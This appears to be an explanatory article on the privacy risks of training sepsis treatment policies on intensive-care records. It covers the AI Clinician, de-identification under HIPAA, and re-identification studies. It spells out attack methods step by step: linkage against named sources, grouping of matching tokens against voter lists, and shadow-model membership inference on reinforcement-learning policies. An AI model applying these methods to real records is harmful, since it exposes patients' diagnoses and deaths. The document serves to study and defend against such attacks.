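# Privacy risks in patient data used to train treatment policies

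## How is a treatment policy learned from patient records?

A treatment policy is a rule that takes a patient's current condition and recommends a treatment. Researchers use computers to learn these policies from the records of earlier patients, most often in intensive care, where monitors and nurses' charts record in detail what staff did and what happened next. This creates two privacy risks. The records are so detailed that they can identify a patient even after the hospital removes the name. Someone who obtains the policy may also be able to trace it back to the patients whose records were used to create it.

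Much of the research concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, attributes this focus to the sequence of decisions doctors make when treating sepsis and the large collections of records that exist. Doctors repeatedly decide how much fluid to give through a drip and how much to give of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either does harm, and trials have not settled the best balance between them.

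Most later work is modeled on the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified database of 61,532 admissions to the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2019, so a person treated between 2008 and 2012 can appear in both. MIMIC-IV holds about 65,000 patients, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of a later sepsis study. Researchers must complete training in research ethics and sign a data use agreement to get access. More than 4,000 people and institutions had gained access by the time of Komorowski (2019), *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, the doctoral thesis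 behind the AI Clinician.

The team selected 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Some later work, including *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describes these as 17,083 patients, but the thesis counts 14,493 people, some of whom were admitted more than once. A privacy safeguard designed around one admission protects a person with three admissions less well.

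### One patient as a table

The team estimated the onset of each patient's sepsis from the first antibiotic prescription or the first sample sent for culture, whichever came earlier. They then divided the period from 24 hours before that time to 48 hours after it into four-hour blocks, up to 18 per patient. For each block they extracted up to 48 variables, including age, weight, blood pressure, blood tests, ventilator settings, urine output, and the doses of the two treatments. When a block held several heart-rate readings, they averaged them.

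The patient's condition in one four-hour block is the *state*. Since 48 variables allow a practically endless number of conditions, the team used a clustering algorithm to sort every block in the training data into 750 groups of similar patients, and added two end states, discharge and death. The *action* is the treatment given during the block. The team divided each of the two treatments into five levels, the lowest being none, which gives 25 possible actions. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome. It is +100 at the end if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if not, and zero at every earlier step. The whole sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. One step of it, consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, is a *transition*.

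Komorowski gives a short example in the thesis. With the action codes turned back into doses, it reads:

| Step | State | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | up to 50 mL | none | 0 |
| 2 | 116 | up to 50 mL | 0.08–0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 709 | 50–180 mL | none | 0 |
| 4 | 313 | 50–180 mL | none | 0 |
| 5 | 191 | none | none | 0 |
| End | 752 (death) | – | – | −100 |

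The last row gives the outcome at 90 days, so this patient may have died at home, weeks after the fifth step. MIMIC-III includes such deaths because its curators linked the hospital's records to the US Social Security Administration's death file. A trajectory can therefore include events that happened outside the hospital.

### From trajectories to a rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a policy to increase a numerical reward. Programs that play Go or Atari games do this by trial and error over enormous numbers of games. Researchers can't let a program experiment on septic patients, so they use offline reinforcement learning, which learns the policy from a fixed set of past trajectories.

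The central quantity is the *Q-value*, written Q(s, a). It is the total reward to expect after giving treatment *a* to a patient in state *s* and choosing the best treatment at every later step. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of itself:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, which the team estimated by counting how often past patients in state *s* went there after treatment *a*. R(s′) is the reward on arrival. The last term is the value of the best treatment a′ available in s′. The discount γ, which the team set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Discounted back to the first row of the table, the example patient's −100 is worth about −96.

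The learned policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state. The team found this policy by policy iteration. The computer starts with a random policy, calculates its Q-values, switches each state to the treatment with the highest one, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

They also scored what the doctors had actually done, and this calculation shows how one patient affects the result. It works backwards through a trajectory from the last step, moving each Q-value a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. If all values begin at zero, the example patient's death lowers the value of "no drugs in state 191" to −10, the value of the treatment before it to −0.99, and the one before that to about −0.1. The team repeated the procedure for 500,000 trajectories drawn at random from a training set of 13,666 admissions, so each admission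 was used about 37 times on average.

The 752 states and 25 actions make 18,800 combinations, and 72.5% of them never occurred in the training data. Another 1,643 occurred exactly once, so each of those entries comes from one patient during one four-hour block. Komorowski discarded combinations with five or fewer occurrences because a single fluke recovery could otherwise make a bad treatment look excellent. The pruning also happens to remove entries that rest on one moment of one person's care, though six occurrences can still come from one long stay.

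### How good are the policies?

A learned policy often recommends treatments that the patients in the records did not receive, so their outcomes under the policy are unknown. Off-policy evaluation estimates these outcomes from the records. The AI Clinician does this by giving each past trajectory a weight. At each step, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would, then multiplies these ratios along the trajectory. The estimate depends heavily on patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have, because a few disagreements shrink a patient's weight to almost nothing.

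By this measure the AI Clinician did well. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals and estimated a median value of 84.5 for its policy against 56.9 for the doctors', on the scale from −100 to +100. But the test used only existing records, and the estimate is fragile. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that for one sepsis policy and a cohort of 3,855 patients, the effective sample size was only a few dozen. A policy's estimated value can therefore depend largely on the records of a few dozen people, which makes the estimate unreliable and may put those people's privacy at risk if researchers publish the details.

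Critics led by Russell Jeter also objected that, under the same method, a policy of giving no drugs at all often outscored the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered that a no-drug policy is scored only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain their own policy's score, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the treatment the system recommends. In the other 237, patients rarely received that treatment, and these are the states where the critics expected problems. Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use on patients, and its developers called it "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

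Doubts remain about newer algorithms. In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024), Choi, Oh and colleagues replaced the 750 groups with a neural network that uses 47 variables directly, and estimated survival 10.03% higher on MIMIC-III. Their estimate is the survival rate among patients who happened to receive the recommended doses, and they caution that a clinical trial might give a different result. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Results changed with the choice of metric and the definition of states and rewards, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones.

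The difficulty in learning a treatment policy may lie in the records themselves. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on 33,779 intensive-care patients to predict how sick each would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later. Including the actual doses barely improved the predictions. Park and colleagues say this could be because the doctors' choices varied too little to produce visible differences in outcome, or because the models failed to make use of the doses. The benefit to be weighed against the privacy risk is therefore still a contested estimate.

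### Why a policy needs more data than a prediction

A model that predicts whether a patient will die can learn from one row per person, containing measurements on admission and the outcome. Learning a treatment policy also requires the order of events, because the Bellman equation relates each state to the one that followed it. The records must keep the doses too, since they are the thing under study and off-policy evaluation compares them step by step. Deaths supply all of the negative reward. If a hospital deleted the records of patients who died because those records are the easiest to recognise, the policy would be learned only from treatments that ended well.

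Studies divide patient records into time steps of different lengths. Four-hour steps were a compromise between catching sudden changes and handling blood tests that staff take only a few times a day. Park and colleagues used one-hour steps, for a total of more than two million, about 61 per patient.

Attempts to make policies safer also tend to require more information about patients. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether the data include every variable that influenced the doctor, because otherwise the analysis will confuse the effects of severe illness with the effects of treatment. For example, very sick patients get fluids early and die more often, so a naive analysis would wrongly attribute the deaths to the fluids. Records from the end of life can also mislead. Once doctors withdraw treatment as futile, their decisions no longer aim at survival, and a policy trained on those decisions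 would learn spurious advice. Komorowski therefore used a rule of thumb to exclude patients who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection, after staff had stopped vasopressors. The rule probably misclassified some people, though Komorowski found it more reliable than the databases' code status entries, which record whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient. A dependable record of the decision to withdraw treatment would work better, but that decision is also one of the most intimate facts in a medical file.

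Hospitals sometimes resolve this conflict in favour of privacy, which limits the research. Komorowski also tested the system on a British intensive-care database and had hoped to use its diagnosis codes to pick out the patients with sepsis. The curators had removed many of the codes from the anonymised version because they could potentially identify patients, so Komorowski had to use a cruder definition of sepsis.

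The basic method has changed little. *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) still starts from 18 four-hour steps in MIMIC-III, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which has a language model propose the treatments, learns from 39,425 transitions in the same database. However, the kinds of records used are expanding. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, derive the reward from clinicians' written notes, which are much harder to strip of identifying detail than a column of blood pressures.

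### What leaves the hospital, and who might attack it

Three kinds of attack recur in this field. Re-identification links a de-identified record to a named person. Membership inference determines whether a person's data helped to train a model. Attribute inference uses data or a model to infer an unknown fact about a person, such as a diagnosis. Membership alone can also reveal a diagnosis. Everyone in the AI Clinician's training set had sepsis at one Boston hospital, so anyone who learns that a neighbour is in the set also learns that the neighbour had sepsis.

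A hospital that takes part in this work may release four things, and each gives a different group of people access to different material.

| What leaves | Who may hold it | What an attacker could try |
|---|---|---|
| The records | Researchers with access rights, or a thief | Match a known illness, its timing or a death to one trajectory, then read the rest |
| A simulator | Anyone, if its makers post it | Search for entries that rest on a single patient |
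| The policy | Device makers, other hospitals, anyone with the file | Test whether it fits a known person's history suspiciously well |
| Its recommendations | Ward staff, or users of an app | Enter many invented patients and compare the advice |

A simulator here is a program that generates artificial patients. The AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities works as one. Komorowski and colleagues used it to generate 2.5 million virtual trajectories, which had a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data. The public benchmark ICU-Sepsis includes the same type of simulator.

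Researchers disagree on how freely to share a trained policy. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) handles its model's weights like patient data, sharing them only on request and with proof of access rights to MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC Sepsis IQL Offline RL Policy*, also trained on MIMIC-IV, can be downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It takes 62 measurements and returns a score for each of 25 treatments, which gives an attacker far more information than a single recommended dose would.

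## Can patients be recognised in de-identified records?

Before a hospital gives researchers patient records for learning a treatment policy, it normally de-identifies them by removing or altering names, dates and other details that point to a person. This stops a stranger from reading patients' names in the file. The protection is weaker against someone who already knows something about a patient, and how much weaker depends on how much medical detail is left in the file.

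### How hospitals de-identify records

American hospitals follow the HIPAA Privacy Rule, a set of federal regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule allows two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, both for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, lists them:

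| Group | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Places and dates | Areas smaller than a state; all dates except the year, including birth, admission, discharge and death |
| Personal numbers | Social security; medical record; health plan; account; certificate or licence numbers |
| Machines and the internet | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
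| The body | Fingerprints, voice prints and other biometrics; full-face photographs |
| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

A hospital may still keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it may report ages of 90 and over as a single category. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

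The other method is expert determination. Someone with statistical training examines the data and documents that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small", given other information the recipient could reasonably get. The expert may allow details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact dates, or may insist on removing more than Safe Harbor requires. HHS concedes that both methods leave some risk, but the Privacy Rule no longer restricts the use of records that meet either standard.

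Dates cause the most trouble because learning a treatment policy requires the order and spacing of events. Many curators therefore shift dates. In MIMIC-III, the Boston database behind the AI Clinician, they moved all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, so that every stay appears to fall between 2100 and 2200. This preserves the exact gaps between events, the time of day and the day of the week, and roughly preserves the season. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset on suicide risk that gives the year of each visit and counts every other date in days before or after that visit. Someone who knows that a colleague went into hospital twice, 43 days apart, can still search for that gap in either dataset.

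Clinicians' notes are harder to de-identify because a name can appear anywhere in a sentence. Some programs look for names with rules and dictionaries, and others use trained models. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found 39% of the names in another, a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) points out that, once names are found, blacking them out can remove clinical content, while replacing each one with a new random name makes it impossible to follow a person from note to note. Using the same false name throughout keeps a patient's notes linked, but an attacker can then see the link too.

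Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, a preprint from Erlangen, tested automated de-identification on 400 German clinical letters about 270 patients. They ran 13 detection programs together and replaced whatever any of them flagged. The programs missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier, and about 13% of the ordinary words were altered. The damage to drug information matters most for treatment research. With all 15 of the team's programs in use, a model that picks out medications scored 0.346 out of 1, compared with 0.371 on the original letters. Replacing only what a majority of the programs flagged did almost no damage, but it let more names through.

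The team then tried to recognise patients from the words around their names. After replacement, a trained program ranked the right person first in 0.71% of 138 attempts, close to the 0.48% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence of protection, because the program's success rate was only 2.73% on the original letters. More than half of the patients appeared in a single letter, and discharge letters are worded much alike. Maier and colleagues attribute the low figure more to the collection than to the protection. On a large collection of business emails, whose writers wrote often and in different styles, a simpler version of the attack succeeded 72% of the time before replacement and 0.9% after it, or 3.9% with training. The German names were also artificial, inserted into letters that someone else had already de-identified, and the team left the dates in. Real hospital notes could be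 easier to attack.

Patients may still be recognisable even after every listed identifier is removed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of children with cancer, who can be identified by the combination of a specialist clinic's name, a rare diagnosis and a date of service.

### How a linkage attack works

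That example relies on linkage, which means matching details in a record against the same details in a source that contains names. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011), in *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, explain it with an invented patient, Alan Smith. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker obtains the de-identified records, which give each person's sex, year of birth and a test result.
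2. The attacker finds a source with names. It could be a voter list, an obituary, or simply what a neighbour or former spouse remembers.
3. The attacker picks out the details that appear in both. These are *quasi-identifiers*: facts such as sex, postcode or date of admission that don't name anyone but narrow the field.
4. The attacker looks for a combination that fits one person. If Alan is the only man in the population born in 1962, then a record of a man born in 1962 must be his.
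5. The attacker reads the rest of the record and learns Alan's test result.

Alan is *unique*, meaning nobody else in the population has the same values on the quasi-identifiers. Being unique only within the released data is weaker. A file may contain one man born in 1959 while the town has several. If John Smith is one of them, an attacker can be certain the record is his only if they know he is in the file, because then no other record could be his.

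Patients have been recognised in de-identified records. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching a de-identified dataset to the electoral register, as Mazzone (2020) recounts in *De-identification of clinical time series for predictive modeling*, a student report from Edinburgh. A Canadian broadcaster later obtained a government database of drug reactions through an access-to-information request. According to *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, its journalists matched one entry to published obituaries, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a particular drug, contacted her family and broadcast the story.

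El Emam and colleagues studied how many people are open to this kind of matching, and whether following them over time increases the risk. They used records of 928,708 people in Montreal from Quebec's public health insurer, covering 1996 to 2006, to estimate uniqueness for the whole city. Almost 98% of residents were unique on full postcode, date of birth and sex. Postcode alone identified almost nobody in a single year, but a person's postcodes over two years were unique for 17.4% of the population, over five years for 35%, and over eleven years for about 43%.

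A list of addresses is a simple trajectory, so it is a useful parallel to a list of treatments. The first three characters of the postcode, combined with sex and month of birth, carried little risk for one year, but over five years they made close to 40% of people unique. That share grew more slowly as years were added, because about 48% of residents never moved, so a further year usually repeated an address the attacker already had.

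### Hiding patients in groups

The standard defence against linkage is *k-anonymity*. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* records. With *k* at 20, an attacker who knows all of Alan's quasi-identifiers still has at least 20 candidate records, so a guess has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Curators achieve this by generalising values, such as replacing an exact age with a ten-year band, and by deleting records that still stand out. K-anonymity only limits the attacker's ability to identify which record is Alan's. If all 20 patients in the group died, the attacker still learns that Alan died.

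El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012), in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, adapted k-anonymity to patients' care histories. They prepared three years of insurance claims from 113,000 Californian patients for the Heritage Health Prize, a public competition to predict how long people would spend in hospital. They removed patients with highly stigmatised conditions, including HIV, and cut some claims from the 5% of patients who had the most. They then generalised the remaining data until, with few exceptions, each patient's probability of re-identification was no more than 5%.

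To test the result, an independent programmer wrote a simulated attack. The program picked a patient at random 10,000 times. Each time, it gave the attacker the patient's age band, sex, days in hospital and up to five facts of every other kind, such as diagnoses or lengths of stay. The attacker matched the patient correctly 0.84% of the time. When the attacker knew up to 15 facts of each kind, and also which facts came from the same claim, the figure rose to 3.87%. These rates are low partly because the attacker didn't know whether the target was in the data.

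The competition data would be useless for learning a sepsis policy, though, because the team had rounded the time of each claim to four-week intervals. The AI Clinician covers at most 72 hours in four-hour steps, so an entire course of sepsis would fall inside one interval.

The conflict comes from the number of possible combinations. Simon and colleagues note that 20 yes-or-no facts allow over a million, so even millions of records will include many unique ones. A treatment trajectory allows far more, since 25 possible treatments at each of 18 steps give 25¹⁸ sequences, about 10²⁵, before counting blood pressure or any other measurement. The AI Clinician's developers had 17,083 admissions. Some of these would share a sequence, because many patients receive neither fluids nor vasopressors for long periods, but most of the others would be unique. To put them in groups of 20, a curator would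 have to merge doses and times until the records showed little about the treatment. Mazzone, who worked on MIMIC-III, reaches the same conclusion about intensive-care records in general and tried a weaker guarantee. It groups patients only by certain features of their measurements that an attacker might know, particularly from wearable health trackers.

### How many treatment steps single out a patient?

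By a rough calculation, an attacker might need only 28 hours of treatment data to single out one patient among 17,000. That takes about 14 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of candidates and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The calculation assumes that each four-hour treatment step carries 2 bits, as it would if a patient were equally likely to receive any of four treatments. About 4,250 candidates would then remain after one step, 1,060 after two, 270 after three, and one after seven.

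Seven steps is a minimum for singling out a patient, since two patients can receive the same sequence by chance. With seven steps, or 14 bits, a given patient would have a unique sequence only about 35% of the time. With nine steps, or 18 bits, that would rise to about 94%.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but the treatment at one step tells you a lot about the next. A patient on a vasopressor at noon is probably still on it at four o'clock, just as a Montreal resident is probably still at last year's address. If the treatment stayed the same 80% of the time, each step after the first would add only about one bit, and the attacker would need 13 steps to collect 14 bits. Some treatments are also more common than others, so learning that a patient received no vasopressor rules out few people, while an unusually high dose might identify someone at once. The attacker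 would also have to work out which step corresponds to which time, because each trajectory in the AI Clinician's data starts 24 hours before an estimated onset of sepsis that no outsider would know.

The heart rate, urine output and dozens of blood tests in a record would make the patient easier to recognise, because they would give an attacker who had them more information at every step.

No study in this group has directly attacked real treatment trajectories, and the best-known attack on a detailed time series used motion-sensor data instead. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied 14,451 Americans who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week as part of a national health survey. They imagined an employer that holds names, demographic details and fitness-tracker data for its staff, then receives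 de-identified health records that include similar data. A machine-learning program was trained on each person's movements from Monday to Wednesday, in 20-minute blocks. It then matched the Thursday and Friday data to the right person for about 95% of adults and 86% of children.

The matches depended more on demographics than on movement. The program matched about 81% of adults from age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth alone, and about 6% from movement alone. With only age, sex and movement, it matched 32%. Averaging the sensor data over whole days still left 87% of adults identifiable, again mostly because of the six demographic facts. Removing those facts from a treatment dataset would be a simple protection, but age affects treatment, so a policy would need it in some form.

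The 6% is not reassuring about treatment records, because Na and colleagues compared different days in a person's life, and people move differently from day to day. Someone trying to find a known patient in MIMIC is comparing two accounts of the same hours, which should agree.

### Joining records from several hospitals

Critically ill patients often move between hospitals, so researchers who want a patient's complete trajectory have to link the records without exchanging names. They often use tokens, which are scrambled codes that each hospital makes by combining personal details such as first initial, surname, date of birth and sex. Nobody can reverse the codes, and the same person gets the same code at every hospital.

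*Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (Eliazar, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to identify people from the tokens that stand in for their names, without breaking the code. It relies on people sometimes sharing a token. Suppose three people called J. Doe, all women born on 9 May 1990, live in different parts of the country. Their records carry the same token, and each also gives a year of birth, sex and partial ZIP code. The attacker groups the records by token and notes each group's set of partial ZIP codes. The attacker does the same with a voter list, where the names are visible, and looks for a group with the same set. If only one matches, the attacker knows which name the token stands for and can use the partial ZIP codes to tell which record belongs to which J. Doe.

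The team ran this attack on samples of 25 million people from the voter lists of Florida, North Carolina and Ohio. The choice of token made an enormous difference:

| Details in the token | People re-identified |
|---|---|
| Full name, date of birth, full ZIP code | 0.00% |
| First initial, surname, date of birth, sex | 0.93% |
| Sound of first name and surname, partial ZIP code | 45.23% |

The first token is safe because almost nobody shares it, so it produces no groups to compare. Risk also rises with dataset size, although people are usually harder to identify in larger datasets. Common tokens exposed fewer than 1% of people in datasets of under a million, and 10–20% in simulated datasets of 250 million. These figures exclude people who could be identified from demographics alone, so they measure only the risk that the tokens add. They also assume that the attacker has a voter list covering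 the same people. When the list was four times larger than a dataset of 50 million, the attacker's success rate for one common token fell from 4.4% to 2.9%.

This attack is a minor concern for a sepsis study with tens of thousands of patients, but it would matter for a policy learned from a national collection of records. Eliazar and colleagues say that a hospital network can almost remove the risk by choosing a more specific token, or by having an outside party match the tokens without seeing the demographic details.

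### Why researchers disagree about the risk

In *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), from Beth Israel Deaconess, MIT and elsewhere, looked for real cases of patients being identified. They examined 65 papers and searched more than 10,000 American news outlets from September 2016 to September 2021. They found 186 news stories about re-identification, of which 143 discussed it in the abstract, 20 reported research and 23 described real cases. None of the real cases involved health data. They concluded that the danger of sharing de-identified records is small compared with the harm of withholding them. They expect withholding records to slow medical research and to shut out poorer countries in particular.

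Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's announcement of the review, *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022), adds that thieves stole the health records of nearly 100 million people in data breaches over the same period. This helps explain the lack of incidents, because criminals who want names, addresses and social security numbers can get them by breaking into a hospital's servers and have no reason to work them out from a research file.

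However, the search would have missed many cases. It counted only cases that somebody reported, and an employer who looks up a worker, or a man who looks up his former wife, would not tell a newspaper. It covered only American news, so the Canadian broadcaster's story would not have appeared. It also ended before capable language models were widely available, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* cites attacks using such models that succeeded even on notes cleaned by strong systems. The hospital's announcement reports that the search of scientific papers found no cases, whereas Seastedt and colleagues describe them as scarce in the review itself.

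The people who judge the risk low also have a stake in the answer. Leo Anthony Celi, the review's senior author, helped to create MIMIC and is one of the AI Clinician's developers. The review relies in part on an earlier survey of attacks on health data, which found that they rarely succeed against records de-identified to modern standards. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) disclosed that all of that survey's authors do paid work advising governments and companies on de-identification. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but they are a reason to examine the evidence rather than rely on the conclusions.

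The attack studies have the opposite weakness. They show what an attacker could do with the right information, and they tend to assume a well-informed attacker. Na and colleagues gave their attacker the correct age, income and education of every target. Seastedt and colleagues point out that a program that matches two de-identified files, as other researchers have done with chest X-rays taken years apart, identifies nobody unless one of the files has a name attached.

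Simon and colleagues offer the most useful way to reconcile the two positions. A record is at risk when it is both unusual and matched by a named source the attacker holds that contains the same details. They point out that the exact amounts of your last five bank transactions are probably unique, but identify you only to someone who already has your bank records. The risk also depends on which people the two sources cover. If three research records share the same details, and the named source covers exactly the same people as the research file, each match has a 1 in 3 chance of being right. If the named source covers five times as many people, the chance falls to about 1 in 15.

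The most detailed part of a treatment trajectory is probably not the greatest privacy risk, because hardly anyone outside the hospital knows details such as the dose of vasopressor a patient received at four in the morning. Those who do are mostly staff, or thieves with a copy of the hospital's file, and they already have most of the information in the research record.

Ordinary facts are a bigger worry. A neighbour might know that a man in his sixties went into intensive care on a Saturday in winter and died twelve days later, and somehow also know that he is among the AI Clinician's 17,000 patients. If admissions are spread evenly, about 600 of those patients were admitted on a winter Saturday, and about 300 of them were men. Matching his age might leave 60 or so, and matching the exact time to death perhaps only one. The neighbour would first need access to MIMIC, whose users must agree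 not to identify anyone. But all of those facts are in the raw database, so the neighbour would not need to know anything about his treatment.

Simon and colleagues kept the psychiatric histories in their suicide dataset but proposed deleting the year of the visit and the health system where it took place, because an outsider could match those two fields to death records. The equivalent for MIMIC would be to scramble the weekday and the season, which a sepsis policy hardly needs.

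## What can a trained treatment policy reveal about its patients?

A treatment policy can reveal information about the patients whose records it was trained on, even if the hospital keeps those records private and releases only the policy. The policy contains no names, dates or blood tests and returns only a treatment, but its recommendation for each condition depends on what happened to past patients in that condition. Many offline methods stay close to the treatments doctors gave, since the records hold no evidence about any others. If only one patient in the records had a particular mix of very low blood pressure and failing kidneys, the policy might repeat the dose that patient received.

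Komorowski deleted rare entries like this from the AI Clinician's table. A neural network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so its developers can't search for an entry based on one patient.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, give a simple example of a policy memorising its training data. They trained a policy to reach a goal on a small grid map without hitting obstacles. When they removed every obstacle, the policy still followed the same route, so its movements revealed information about the original map.

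### How shadow models work

The standard method of membership inference uses practice models, called shadow models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) traces it to a 2017 paper by Shokri and others. The attacker gathers records similar to the private ones and trains several shadow models on parts of them, keeping track of which records each model trained on. Models tend to make more confident predictions about records they trained on, so the attacker trains a classifier to spot that difference in the shadow models' output. The attacker then gives the real model the record in question and runs the classifier on its output to predict whether the model trained on that record.

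The difference is largest when a model overfits, doing much better on its training data than on new data. In 2018, Yeom and others linked the size of this gap to the attacker's chance of success. In 2022, Carlini and others found that the usual shadow-model attack underestimates how much a model leaks if the model has memorised anything, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model is safe.

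A treatment policy is harder to attack than a diagnostic model. An attacker can check how confidently a diagnostic model gives the correct diagnosis, but nobody knows the right dose for a past patient. Each patient's data is also a sequence of steps, and the learning algorithm usually shuffles the steps from all patients together during training.

### The attack on simulated robots

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to offline reinforcement learning. Their policies controlled three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. A separate program, the collector, first moved each robot and recorded its trajectories. The policy then learned from these recordings through batch-constrained Q-learning. This algorithm trains one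 network to imitate the recorded actions and another to estimate Q-values, then picks the highest-valued action from those the first network generates.

The attacker can't see inside the policy, only what it does. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker gets new trajectories from the collector and trains a shadow policy on them with the same algorithm.
2. The attacker runs the shadow policy from the starting positions of those trajectories and records its actions.
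3. The attacker pairs each training trajectory with the one that the shadow policy produced from the same start, keeping only the actions. These pairs count as members. Pairs that use trajectories from outside the shadow policy's training data count as non-members.
4. The attacker trains a neural network to tell the two kinds of pair apart.
5. The attacker pairs the suspect trajectory with the real policy's output from the same start, and runs the network on the pair.

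Gomrokchi and colleagues ran the attack on single trajectories and on groups of 50. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Robot | Steps in trajectory | Accuracy, one trajectory | Accuracy, group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 67% | 72% |
| Hopper | 500 | 84% | 97% |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 55% | 65% |
| Half-cheetah | 200 | 81% | 96% |
| Ant | 10 | 62% | 88% |
| Ant | 200 | 79% | 98% |

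According to the paper's abstract, the single-trajectory attack exceeded 84% in three tasks, but only the hopper task reached 84%, with an error of ±11 points. The group attack did worse than the single-trajectory attack when the groups were small, such as five or fewer hopper trajectories.

Longer trajectories leaked more. Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that they produce a better policy, whose actions relate more predictably to the training data. A longer sequence also gives the network more to compare. The order of the steps mattered too. When the team rebuilt the training trajectories from steps drawn at random from the whole collection, accuracy fell significantly. The learning algorithm had also shuffled the steps, but the finished policy's behaviour still carried traces of their original order.

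### Trajectories or collectors?

A high score doesn't prove that the policy memorised individual trajectories. For example, a policy might be learned at a hospital where doctors start vasopressors early, and the test might mix that hospital's patients with those of a hospital where doctors wait. A classifier could score well by separating the two groups by the timing of the drug alone, without being able to tell which of the first hospital's patients were in the training data.

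The robot experiments may have this flaw. In *PrivAttack*, a 2020 precursor by Gomrokchi and others, each policy collected its own training data, and the "mismatched" pairs combined trajectories from different policies. The 2021 paper also labels pairs by whether both trajectories belong to the same trained model. If the non-member trajectories came from a data-collecting policy that behaved differently, the network may have learned to recognise that policy.

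In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a test that removes this possibility. They split a single dataset at random, trained policies on each part, and used the other part as non-members, so members and non-members came from the same collector. They kept the earlier attack's network and settings. Across three simulated tasks and four learning algorithms, the attack's accuracy was between 45% and 48%, no better than guessing. On the ant task with batch-constrained Q-learning, accuracy fell from 79% in the original experiment to 45%, even though the ant's trajectories were several times longer, which should have helped the attacker.

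Du and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the attack scored only about 50% even on the pairs it had trained on, so it had learned nothing. A better-tuned attack might learn something. Still, the attack failed the fairest available test of whether it can pick out single trajectories.

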